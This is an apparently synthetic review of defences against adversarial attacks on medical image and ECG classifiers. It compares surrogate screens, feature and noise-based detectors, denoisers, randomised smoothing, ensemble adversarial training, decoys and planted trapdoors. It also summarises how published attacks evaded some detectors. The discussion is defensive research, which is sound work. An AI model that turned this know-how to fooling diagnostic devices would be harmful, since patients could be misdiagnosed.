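For ECGs, a defender can compare two signals instead of two models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review, describes a method by Cai and Venkatasubramanian that checks an ECG against the patient's arterial blood pressure, since both reflect the same heartbeat. The method detected altered ECGs with over 90% accuracy. To pass this check, an attacker would have to alter both signals consistently. A single X-ray has no second signal to compare it with.

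### Would a very different kind of network make a better surrogate?

A group at the New Jersey Institute of Technology has tested medical sign-activation networks, in which each hidden unit outputs only +1 or −1. Most small changes to the input leave a unit's output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary training fails. The group instead starts from random weights, moves a few randomly chosen ones up or down, and keeps the changes that reduce the loss. It repeats this from 100 starting points and combines the outputs of the 100 resulting networks by vote.

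In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks based on Stochastic Descent Sign Activation Networks*, Yang, Shih and Roshan compared three versions of a sign activation network with four other models on brain MRI, chest X-rays and slides of bowel tissue. They attacked each model with HopSkipJump, which uses only a model's labels to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, then gave the altered images to the other models. The two best sign networks classified 88.9% of these images correctly, compared with 38.9% for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network.

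These percentages measure correct diagnoses, not detections, and they come from very few images. Each attack took several hours, so the team attacked only five images per dataset. The published percentages are consistent with about 18 to 27 altered images per model. A small conventional network with one hidden layer scored 81.5%, as did LeNet, an early convolutional design. If all these models were tested on 27 images, the best sign networks diagnosed only two more correctly than either of these.

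On chest X-rays, ResNet18 also faced a harder test, because images made to fool the sign networks had changed roughly 18 to 28 times as much as was necessary to fool ResNet18. The smallest change that fooled ResNet18 averaged 0.5 in $\ell_2$ distance, while the changes that fooled the sign networks averaged between 9.3 and 14.8.

A defender's surrogate needs to detect attacks made against the diagnostic network. Yang and colleagues list the individual outcomes for one image. The version altered to fool ResNet18 fooled none of the other six models, so any of them would have revealed the attack by disagreeing with ResNet18. This is encouraging, but HopSkipJump is designed to move an image just across the decision boundary, and such attacks often transfer poorly.

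A sign-activation network could plausibly be a useful surrogate, because a network trained without gradients may respond to different changes from those that fool a standard one. However, the group did not test one as a screen. Evidence from everyday photographs supports choosing an independently trained model over one trained to imitate the main model. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), images altered to fool a ResNet50 also fooled an independently trained ResNet18 44.2% of the time, and fooled a student distilled from the ResNet50 more often. The student was no more vulnerable than the independent model to attacks built on an unrelated network, so it seems to have inherited the ResNet50's particular weaknesses.

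A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has even less in common with a convolutional network, yet it classified only 57.1% of the transferred medical images correctly, so being different is not enough to make a good second model. *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System* proposes a random forest as the second model for tasks such as reading road signs. It flags an image if the deep network's answer is not among the forest's few most likely answers. With only two diagnoses, a list of two would always include the network's answer, so the list can hold only one and the method becomes the same as the label rule.

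A sign-activation surrogate would also raise false alarms. On clean chest X-rays, the best sign network was 91.3% accurate and ResNet18 was 94.3%, so they could disagree on 3% to 14% of images. The gap can be wider on ECGs. In *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series*, by Yang, Yang and colleagues, a convolutional model classified 99.6% of one set of recordings correctly and the better sign network 93.3%, so they disagreed on at least 6.3%. Fooling the sign networks took larger changes on average, but the group says an automatic way to detect those changes still has to be developed.

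### Detectors that read the diagnostic network

A defender with access to the diagnostic network can look for signs of an attack in its internal features. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested four ways of doing this on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The most accurate used kernel density, which measures how close an image's features lie to those of training images with the same diagnosis:

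$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of training images with diagnosis $k$, $z$ gives an image's features, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. An unaltered image usually has many close neighbours and so a high density, while an altered image that the network wrongly places in class $k$ may lie far from the real members of that class and so have a low density.

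The table shows the lowest and highest AUC for each detector across FGSM, PGD, a repeated form of FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Detector | Retinal | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 0.993–1.000 | 1.000 |
| Classifier trained on features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987–0.998 |
| Classifier trained on rounded features | 0.989–1.000 | 0.876–0.992 | 0.865–0.955 |
| Local dimensionality | 0.942–0.996 | 0.784–0.969 | 0.648–0.959 |

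Local dimensionality measures how the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours grow. It did poorly at detecting FGSM attacks, so attacks on medical images were not easy to detect with every method.

Ma and colleagues note that similar detectors often have AUCs below 0.80 against some attacks on everyday photographs. They suggest that a medical network responds to a small, simple part of an image, such as a lesion, so the features an attack activates in unrelated areas stand out. This may help a detector that uses those features, but it doesn't show that two models' final answers would differ more on medical images than on photographs.

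They also report perfect detection when they trained a detector on one attack and tested it on another. That result is weaker than it looks because the training and test sets contained altered versions of the same images.

Yao, He and Zhou (2021), in *Medical Aegis*, trained a detector on features from both early and late layers. On retinal photographs and chest X-rays, its AUC was at least 0.967 against every conventional attack except FGSM on one chest X-ray network, where it was 0.895. Against a transfer attack from an attacker's surrogate of a different design, its AUC was 0.98 on both kinds of image, rising to 1.00 when the images were compressed beforehand. The attacks could change each pixel by up to about 6% of its range, far more than most attacks on medical images need.

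A simpler detector reads two signals that don't require a stored set of features. Babuc, in *DAPHne*, combines the size of the loss gradient with the network's lack of confidence:

$$S(x) = \alpha\, g(x) + (1-\alpha)\big(1-c(x)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the normalised size of the gradient, $c$ is the network's highest probability, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A large gradient suggests that a small change to the image could alter the network's answer, as it could for an image close to a decision boundary. Babuc set the threshold using only clean images, so that about 2% of them would trigger an alarm.

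The tests used microscope images of cervical cells and a very small set of 76 bowel lesions. The method detected 84.6% of FGSM attacks, 89.8% to 92.3% of PGD attacks, and 81.6% of attacks made by a generative network. Feature squeezing, set to a similar false-positive rate, detected 81.6% to 83.2% of the FGSM and PGD attacks. It did far worse against strong PGD on everyday photographs, though the data and attack settings differed. A detector using only the network's confidence caught 62% to 71%, which suggests that a medical network's confidence often stays high when an attack succeeds.

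### Detectors trained on attacks or explanations

A separate network can learn to recognise altered images without comparing diagnoses. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained five detectors for networks that identify cancer on chest CT, mammograms and brain MRI. They used clean images and images altered with a repeated form of FGSM for training, then tested the detectors on both that attack and others.

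Against PGD with a budget of 0.004, a ResNet detector was 100% accurate on CT and mammograms and 90.0% accurate on MRI. Accuracy was measured on an even mix of clean and altered images, so it reflects both missed attacks and false positives. The MRI figure could mean a 90% detection rate with a 10% false positive rate, or a 100% detection rate with a 20% false positive rate.

The same detector was only 73.3% accurate against FGSM on MRI. All five detectors did worse as the changes became smaller, although small changes also fooled the diagnostic networks less often. Training the detectors on very small changes helped until the clean and altered images became too similar for a detector to learn the difference.

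Joel and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They removed the images that the detector flagged, and counted wrongly removed clean images as errors. Accuracy on mammograms was 76.4% with detection and 66.6% with adversarial training. On MRI, accuracy was higher with adversarial training (87.9%) than with detection (74.1%). On CT the two were almost equal.

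In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed looked for signs of attack in explanations of the network's predictions. They used SHAP values, which estimate how much each pixel in an image or item in a record contributed to a prediction. On chest X-rays, the important pixels clustered in the chest for genuine images but were more scattered for altered ones.

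Two detectors trained on examples of these explanations were 99% to 100% accurate against the attack they were trained on, but only 46% to 65% accurate against a different attack, where guessing would give about 50%. Another detector learned to reconstruct the explanations of genuine X-rays and treated a large reconstruction error as a warning. Its accuracy was 85% to 88% whether or not the attack was familiar. A hospital that doesn't know which attack to expect would probably do better with this detector than with the other two.

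Attacks on patient records were harder to detect. The best explanation-based detector was 77% accurate on one set of hospital records and 81% on another, while the reconstruction method was 66% and 53% accurate. An attack may change just a few entries in a record, which alters the explanation less.

Watson and Al Moubayed also tested kernel density, but got much worse results than Ma and colleagues. Its accuracy on chest X-rays was 83% to 84% against a familiar attack and 66% to 72% against an unfamiliar one. The different measures don't fully explain this gap, since an AUC above 0.99 guarantees a threshold with at least 93% accuracy on an even mix of clean and attacked images. The attacks may explain some of it, because Watson and Al Moubayed ran PGD only until the diagnosis changed, which could leave an image's features closer to those of clean images. How well feature-based detectors work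 therefore seems to depend considerably on the dataset and the attack.

### Adding noise and watching the prediction

Another kind of detector needs neither a second model nor internal features. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging*, add random noise to each image and measure how far the prediction moves. They do this eight times and take the median, so that one unusual noise pattern doesn't decide the result. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, about three times the largest pixel change in their FGSM and PGD attacks. They flag an image if its prediction moves by more than

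$$\theta = 2 \cdot \mathrm{std}(t)$$

where $t$ is the set of prediction changes that the same noise causes on clean images. If those changes followed a bell curve around zero, this threshold would flag about 5% of clean images.

The researchers explain that noise swamps the small, precise pattern of an attack but hardly affects the rest of the image. This explanation is incomplete, because adding noise doesn't remove the pattern. In the toy linear network from the first section, noise would raise the altered image's score as often as it lowered it, so the median score would tend to stay on the wrong side of the boundary. The test must therefore rely on the curved boundaries of deep networks. An altered image may sit in a narrow region of wrong answers, with correct answers in most directions around it.

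The experiments tested three networks on children's chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, brain MRI with and without tumours, and healthy and diseased retinal photographs. The table gives the percentage detection rate, then the percentage false-positive rate, each averaged over four attacks (FGSM, iterative FGSM, PGD and DeepFool).

| Diagnostic network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retinal |
|---|---|---|---|
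| ResNet50V2 | 99.1 / 2.5 | 97.9 / 2.2 | 93.0 / 4.3 |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3 / 3.7 | 98.1 / 1.8 | 93.7 / 4.4 |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2 / 4.0 | 94.1 / 2.2 | 89.0 / 2.3 |

Overall, the method detected 94.8% of attacks with 3.0% false positives. The weakest result was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs classified by ResNet50V2. The best noise level ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 depending on the network and type of image, but was 0.01 for DeepFool, which makes smaller changes. A hospital would have to choose one level without knowing which attack it would face.

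These averages leave out failed attacks and images that the network had misclassified before the attack. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska ran a more demanding test on all 624 chest X-rays in one test set, including failed attacks and uncertain cases. Detection fell to 86.1%, and false positives stayed at 3.0%. Some of the missed images were harmless because the attack had not changed the diagnosis.

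Detection rose to 98.0%, with 1.8% false positives, when only the 429 X-rays for which the network's original prediction was within 0.2 of the correct answer were counted. That excludes almost a third of the X-rays, and a hospital couldn't select images this way because it wouldn't know the correct answer in advance.

The attacks may also have made the test easier, because the repeated ones stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. This means many of the images probably lay just past the boundary between diagnoses, where noise could easily push them back. An attacker could instead keep altering an image until the network was confident in the wrong diagnosis. Feature squeezing, which relies on a similar comparison, failed on strong attacks in Feldsar and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs.

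Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska object to second-model screens because they require extra training and an attacker can target the second model too. They also say that earlier work with a second model detected attacks well only when the changes were large enough to see. The screens do require extra training, but Han and colleagues found that a second model can also detect small changes in everyday photographs. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska consider their own method resistant to adaptive attacks but did not test it against one, so an attacker may be able to target it too.

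### Comparing the results

The studies used different images and attacks, and most report either an AUC or an accuracy, which can't simply be converted into a detection rate at a known false-positive rate. Babuc's method had an AUC of 0.93 against the weaker PGD attack and detected 89.8% of the attacked images at about 2% false positives. If the scores for clean and attacked images followed two bell curves of equal width, the same AUC would mean detecting only about 51% at that false-positive rate. The AUC of 0.93 that Almalik and colleagues report could therefore describe a useful screen or a poor one.

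The detectors also differ in what they require, which matters to a hospital with a sealed device.

| Detector | Access needed during screening | Uses attack examples to train or calibrate? | Results on medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early classifiers (Almalik and colleagues) | Internal features | No | AUC 0.93 for most successful attacks |
| Kernel density (Ma and colleagues) | Internal features | Yes | AUC at least 0.993 |
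| Gradient and confidence (Babuc) | Gradients and probabilities | No | 81.6–92.3% detected at about 2% false positives |
| Separate ResNet (Joel and colleagues) | None | Yes | 90–100% accuracy against PGD at 0.004 |
| Reconstructed explanations (Watson and Al Moubayed) | Gradients | Yes | 85–88% accuracy on chest X-rays |
| Added noise (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska) | Probabilities | No | 94.8% detected at 3.0% false positives |
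| Independent surrogate | Labels or probabilities | Not necessarily | No direct test found |

For a hospital that can see the device's probabilities, adding noise is currently better supported by evidence than using a surrogate, and it is cheaper to set up. It requires nine readings of each scan instead of one, which could be a problem if the vendor charges per reading. If the device gives only a label, the hospital could still check whether the noise changes the diagnosis, but it would lose the finer measurement that the published results depend on.

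A separate detector like the one Joel and colleagues trained needs no access to the device once the detector is running, but training it requires examples of attacks on the device. A hospital can't compute those examples on a sealed network. It could make them on a defender's surrogate and keep the ones that also fool the device, so the surrogate would be useful even if comparing its diagnoses with the device's proved unreliable. None of these studies tested using a surrogate to train a detector.

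## Can a surrogate neutralise an attack instead of only flagging it?

When a screen flags an altered scan, someone still has to work out the right diagnosis. A defender can also use a surrogate to stop the attack from working. The surrogate can help train a denoiser, a network that cleans each scan before it reaches the diagnostic network. It can supply adversarial examples for training the diagnostic network, or serve as a decoy that leads attackers to changes that fail on the diagnostic network.

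### Training a denoiser with a surrogate

A denoiser $D$ learns from pairs of images, each with a clean scan $x$ and an altered version $\hat{x}$. The simplest loss compares pixels:

$$L_{\mathrm{pixel}} = \lVert x - D(\hat{x}) \rVert$$

An alteration too faint to notice adds very little to this loss, so the denoiser has little reason to remove it. Another loss compares the raw scores $z$ that a network gives to the two images:

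$$L_{\mathrm{score}} = \lVert z(x) - z(D(\hat{x})) \rVert$$

Training on this loss requires gradients from the network that produces the scores, so a hospital with a sealed device would use a surrogate to produce them instead.

In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) tested both losses on chest X-rays labelled as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. Their surrogate was VGG-19, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, which they retrained on the X-rays. They altered X-rays with FGSM and PGD to fool VGG-19, then used the altered images and VGG-19's scores to train the denoisers. They tested the denoisers with VGG-19 and with COVID-Net, which has a different design. The table shows the percentage of X-rays that each network classified correctly.

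| Test | VGG-19 (the surrogate) | COVID-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered X-rays | 91 | 87 |
| FGSM attack, no denoiser | 8 | 64 |
| Attack, denoiser trained on pixels | 8 | 64 |
| Attack, denoiser trained on scores | 82 | 33 |
| Attack, denoiser trained on both | 76 | 38 |

The score-trained denoiser almost fully restored VGG-19's accuracy, but it lowered COVID-Net's by 31 percentage points, on top of the 23 lost to the attack.

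The results for each diagnosis are worse. COVID-Net's F1 score was zero for both COVID-19 and pneumonia, which means it correctly identified no cases of either. Its score for normal X-rays was 0.50, which is what a network would get by calling every image normal if a third of the test images were normal. A hospital that protected a sealed device this way could therefore miss every sick patient whose scan was attacked. Kansal and colleagues give no results for unaltered X-rays passed through the denoiser, so the harm to patients whose scans were not attacked is unknown.

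They suggest that the denoiser came to depend on the surrogate. The score loss rewards any image that makes VGG-19 give the right scores, so the denoiser may learn to add patterns that produce those scores instead of removing the attack. Those patterns could affect COVID-Net differently. Training on several surrogates, or on one distilled from COVID-Net, might reduce the problem, but the study used only one surrogate and did not train it to imitate COVID-Net.

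The denoiser's design has also given uneven results on everyday photographs. It won a 2017 competition on adversarial defences with an average accuracy of 95.3%, but Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that its accuracy was as low as 11.8% against some of the attacks.

A hospital can train a denoiser without a surrogate, but the medical evidence for doing so is weak. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, trained one to reproduce 3,000 clean chest X-rays of children, using only a pixel loss. They tested it on three networks that distinguished bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and healthy lungs. The denoiser raised accuracy under attack by at most 16 percentage points, lowered it by 4 in one test, and never brought it above 49%. Even these gains are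 uncertain because the study's figures conflict, with accuracies above 80% on clean X-rays but F1 scores of only about 0.35.

### Denoised smoothing

A denoiser can also help to provide a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. The most common answer becomes the diagnosis:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big[f(x+\delta) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

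Here $f$ is the original network, $g$ is the smoothed one, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also added noise to scans, but they did so to flag attacks, whereas smoothing uses the vote as the diagnosis.

A small alteration shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No alteration with an $\ell_2$ size below $R$ can change the result, where

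$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the network calls 90% of the noisy copies healthy and 10% diseased. These probabilities correspond to 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32$$

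That is a small radius for a medical image. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 1% of the pixel range, the limit that Bortsova and colleagues used, gives an $\ell_2$ size of $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 3.88, about 12 times the certified radius. With noise whose standard deviation equals the full pixel range, a two-way diagnosis would be guaranteed against such a change only if the network gave the same answer on at least 99.995% of the noisy copies. Smoothing may still stop some attacks larger than the certified radius, but the guarantee does not cover them.

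Ordinary networks also make many mistakes on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, therefore put a denoiser in front of the network:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big]$$

The denoiser only has to remove the random noise that the defender added, not an unknown attack. Salman and colleagues first trained it to restore the original pixels, then fine-tuned it so that a classifier would give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. If the defender could only query the protected classifier, the researchers used surrogates for the fine-tuning.

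Tests of the method used ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the protected network and smaller ResNets as the surrogates. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed network is guaranteed to classify correctly despite any change up to a given size, called the radius. At a radius of about 0.5, it was 4% without a denoiser, 31% with a surrogate-trained denoiser and 33% with a denoiser trained on ResNet-50 itself. A surrogate therefore gave nearly the same protection as access to the network's weights. Retraining the whole classifier on noisy images did better, at 52%, but only a vendor could do that.

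This surrogate-trained denoiser also worked on another network, unlike the one in the COVID-19 study. One likely reason is that it learned to remove random noise, which does not depend on any network's gradients, while the COVID-19 denoiser learned to undo attacks made specifically for VGG-19. On CIFAR-10, one surrogate was enough when Salman and colleagues had first trained the denoiser on pixels, but a denoiser trained only on classifiers' labels needed more.

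The protection reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The smoothed ResNet-50 with a surrogate-trained denoiser classified 56% of them correctly at the settings that gave the 31% result. Accuracy on unaltered images was 34% at the settings that gave a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 1.0. Few hospitals would accept such losses, although accuracy might fall less on a task with two or three diagnoses than on one with 1,000 kinds of object.

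Smoothing also requires running the model on many noisy copies of each scan. Salman and colleagues tested their method on image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 photographs and, to limit cost, only 100 noisy copies of each. Denoisers improved certified accuracy on all four services, and the surrogate-trained ones generally did best.

That limit also restricts the guarantee. Even if all 100 copies of a scan get the same answer, a hospital can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 0.933. With two diagnoses and $\sigma$ at 0.25, the radius is then at most 0.375. With 10,000 copies, it could reach 0.80. A department reading 500 scans a day would need 50,000 readings a day for the smaller radius and 5 million for the larger one.

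Salman and colleagues did not test medical images. Ashraf and colleagues describe a related method, MedRDF, which makes noisy copies of a medical image, has a trained network label each one, and takes a majority vote. Its developers tested it on COVID-19 and skin images without retraining the network. These tests support voting on noisy copies as a medical defence, but they do not show how well a surrogate-trained denoiser would preserve a scan.

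Newer versions of denoised smoothing use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Such a model can remove the noise without a surrogate, but *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) warns that errors accumulate when the model removes noise over several steps, leaving the denoised image substantially different from the clean one.

### Could a denoiser erase a small lesion?

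A pixel loss barely penalises a denoiser for erasing a small lesion. Suppose a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels shows a nodule of 6 by 6 pixels, brighter than the surrounding lung by a tenth of the pixel range. Replacing the nodule with ordinary lung adds $36 \times 0.1^2 = 0.36$ to the total squared error. An error of 1% of the range at every pixel, which a radiologist might not notice, adds $50{,}176 \times 0.01^2$, or about 5.0, which is 14 times as much.

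A surrogate that recognises the lesion can help to prevent it from being erased, because the score loss rises when the lesion disappears. If the surrogate misses the lesion even on the clean scan, the loss may hardly change. The risk would be greatest for rare diseases, which a surrogate may fail to recognise.

The surrogate's guidance can also distort an image in ways that don't affect the surrogate's answer. Salman and colleagues found that their surrogate-trained denoisers had better certified accuracy than those trained only on pixels, but left "strange artifacts" in a very noisy photograph of an elephant. Kansal and colleagues saw similar distortion in X-rays from their score-trained denoiser. Their pixel-trained denoiser left the X-rays looking much like the originals but did nothing to stop the attack. Combining the score and pixel losses made the images look better but lowered VGG-19's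 accuracy under attack by 6 percentage points.

Neither Kansal's team nor Ashraf's measured whether lesions survived denoising. COVID-Net failed to identify any COVID-19 or pneumonia in the processed images, but this does not show whether a radiologist could still see the disease. A hospital could reduce the risk by giving the denoised image only to the diagnostic network and the original to the radiologist. That would not help where the network's output determines which scans a radiologist reads, or in what order.

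### Training the diagnostic network on a surrogate's attacks

A vendor can avoid changing patients' scans by making the diagnostic network harder to fool. In ordinary adversarial training, the network learns from attacks computed on its own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that this can give a false sense of security when the attacks take only one step. The network can lower its training loss without learning to resist attacks, by developing sharp bends in its loss near each training image, so that the gradient points a one-step attack in an unhelpful direction.

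Their tests on ImageNet showed the second problem. They tested an Inception v3 network that had received this training against a one-step attack like FGSM, which could change each pixel by up to about 6% of the pixel range. The network misclassified 27% of images when the attack used its own gradients, but 35% to 36% when the attack used gradients from other networks. When the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 65%.

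Surrogates avoid this problem because the network being trained cannot influence their gradients. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues replaced half of the images in each training batch with adversarial examples. These came sometimes from the network itself and sometimes from previously trained surrogates.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, developed a similar method for attackers who use models that anyone can download. The defender makes adversarial examples on some of those models and trains the network to minimise

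$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(\theta, \hat{x}_i, y)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image. In the second, $\hat{x}_i$ is the image altered by the $i$-th attack, which combines one public model with one attack method, and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that attack. The altered images stay fixed as training updates the network's weights $\theta$, so the defender can make them all in advance.

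The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent. The last column gives accuracy under the most damaging transfer attack in each study. The studies used different attacks, so the figures are comparable only within a study.

| Study and network | Training | Unaltered images | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.0 | 48.8 |
| | Its own one-step attacks | 78.0 | 59.2 |
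| | Its own attacks and two surrogates' | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 80.4 | 55.6 |
| | Its own one-step attacks | 80.2 | 65.5 |
| | Its own attacks and two surrogates' | 79.8 | 73.0 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| | Best white-box adversarial training | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| | Attacks from three public models | 78.6 | 63.0 |

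Training on surrogates' attacks reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. If a diagnostic network lost 1.8 points, a hospital reading 500 scans a day would see about nine more errors daily. That loss is still much smaller than the 17 points lost with the best white-box adversarial training. But the loss depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, Sitawarin and colleagues found that their method reduced accuracy from 81.5% to 76.2%.

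The choice of surrogates mattered more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues grouped public models by training method, such as ordinary training, training on adversarial examples, or training on images with blur and other natural damage, and used one model from each group. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the model trained on damaged images lowered accuracy under the worst attack by about 32 points. Increasing the number of models from 4 to as many as 24 raised accuracy under that attack by only about 1 point and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1 point.

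This small selection also protected against unfamiliar attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues tested 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods, having trained on only a few of those combinations. On ImageNet, accuracy was 70.6% against the most damaging attack used in training and 63.0% against the most damaging attack overall. Attacks from different public models therefore seem to have a lot in common, which helps a defender who can't anticipate them all.

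The protection depends on what the attacker can do. A white-box PGD attack reduced the accuracy of Sitawarin's CIFAR-10 network to 0%, and a 1,000-query attack reduced it to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the inputs raised accuracy under the query attack to 76–80%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96.1% to 88.9–92.6%.

Sitawarin and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't train a model, and warn that someone with a private surrogate might get past the defence. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where attackers can train surrogates on public collections of scans. A vendor could train its network against surrogates made the same way, which might help if they resemble the attacker's.

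Neither study tested medical images. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that adversarial training without a surrogate cut the success rate of attacks on skin photographs by 58%. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 12%, a larger loss than in the other two studies. The paper gives few details of these attacks and is mostly about tampering with training data, so it is weak evidence of what a vendor should expect.

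Only a vendor can use these methods, as with ordinary adversarial training, but they can be faster. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the training data take about half as long with their method as with ordinary adversarial training.

### Releasing a decoy

A defender can try to give attackers a misleading surrogate to build their attacks on. In *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020) put an extra network $P$ in front of the classifier they want to protect, $M$. Attackers can query the combination, $T(x) = M(P(x))$, which acts as a decoy, but they can't query $M$ directly. The aim is for the decoy and $M$ to give the same answer on a clean image, but for changes that fool the decoy to fail on $M$.

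To train $P$, Bernhard and colleagues use the order in which $M$ ranks its answers. Suppose $M$ gives an image a score of 6 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 1 for "lorry". The decoy must still answer "dog", but training pushes its score for "cat" as far below "dog" as possible. This is meant to make the decoy rely on different features from $M$. The loss is

$$L = -\lambda\,\big(h_{M(x)} - h_a\big) + \max\big(0,\; h_b - h_{M(x)}\big)$$

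where $h$ stands for the decoy's scores, $M(x)$ is the protected classifier's answer, $a$ is that classifier's second choice and $b$ is the decoy's second choice. The first term rewards a wide gap between "dog" and "cat". The second penalises the decoy if another answer overtakes "dog", and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Training needs only the protected classifier's scores for each image, not correct labels.

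The team tested the decoy with attacks designed to transfer well, allowing each pixel to change by up to 3% of its range. On photographs of house numbers, the protected classifier was right on 81% of the altered images, compared with 41% when the extra network had simply learned to imitate the classifier's outputs. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the figures were 30% and 15%. As with surrogates for screening, a model that copied the classifier too closely shared more of its weaknesses.

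A defender who runs both models can also flag images on which they disagree. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of attacks that the defender flagged or classified correctly from 30% to 39%. When the protected classifier had already received adversarial training, the share exceeded 80% on all three datasets of small images the team used.

On unaltered images, the decoy was 1.7% to 4.5% less accurate, in relative terms, than the protected classifier. A vendor could put the decoy in a public demonstration and keep the original for hospitals, which would then lose no accuracy. However, this would do little against a dishonest clinician who can query the hospital's version directly. The vendor would also have to keep the decoy's weights secret, because anyone who had them could extract the protected classifier and attack it. Bernhard and colleagues suggest building a decoy with a separate architecture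 that a defender could release openly, but leave this for future work.

The method may also be poorly suited to diagnosis. When there are only two possible diagnoses, the loss can't change which one comes second, so it mainly rewards confidence. The team tested the method on digits, house numbers and everyday photographs, all with at least ten classes.

### Planting a weakness that attackers will find

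In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) train the protected network itself to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular faint pattern, which they call a trapdoor. An attacker searching for a small change that produces that answer is then likely to find something similar to the trapdoor. Like luring, the method steers the attacker's search, but it only flags the attack and doesn't restore the diagnosis.

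The defender first chooses a pattern, such as five small squares scattered across the image, and blends it into some of the training images. If a pixel has a value of 0.40, the pattern's value there is 1.00 and the blend is 10%, the new value is $0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 1.00 = 0.46$. The network then trains on both clean and marked images:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, x + \Delta, y_t)$$

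Here $\Delta$ is the change that the pattern makes and $y_t$ is the answer it should trigger. After training, the defender averages the network's internal activations over many marked images to obtain the trapdoor's signature. The system flags any new image whose activations are too similar to that signature. To protect every answer, the defender plants a different trapdoor for each.

Shan and colleagues report detecting at least 94% of attacks from six methods at a false-positive rate of 5%. The tests covered digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces, and the attacker had the network's weights but not the detector. When an attacker copied the network and trained the trapdoors out of the copy, adversarial examples made on the copy did not transfer to the protected network.

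A medical vendor would have to justify selling a device with a deliberate fault. In these experiments, the trapdoor pattern produced its target answer more than 97% of the time. Someone who learned the pattern could add it to a scan without computing any gradients, and the hospital would then depend entirely on the detector to catch it.

*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack that cut the detection rate of that detector's basic version to 0% without making larger changes to the images. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, so it almost always rated an altered image as less suspicious than a clean one. Shan's team responded by adding randomness and checking more of the network's layers. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes a later attack that evaded a version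 that randomly sampled the network's activations, and the defence's developers confirmed that the attack worked.

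## Does the screen hold against an attacker who knows about it?

The attacks that broke the trapdoor detector were adaptive, meaning the attacker designed them with knowledge of the defence. Surrogate screens need the same kind of test. Most of the detection rates given so far come from attacks designed to fool only the diagnostic network.

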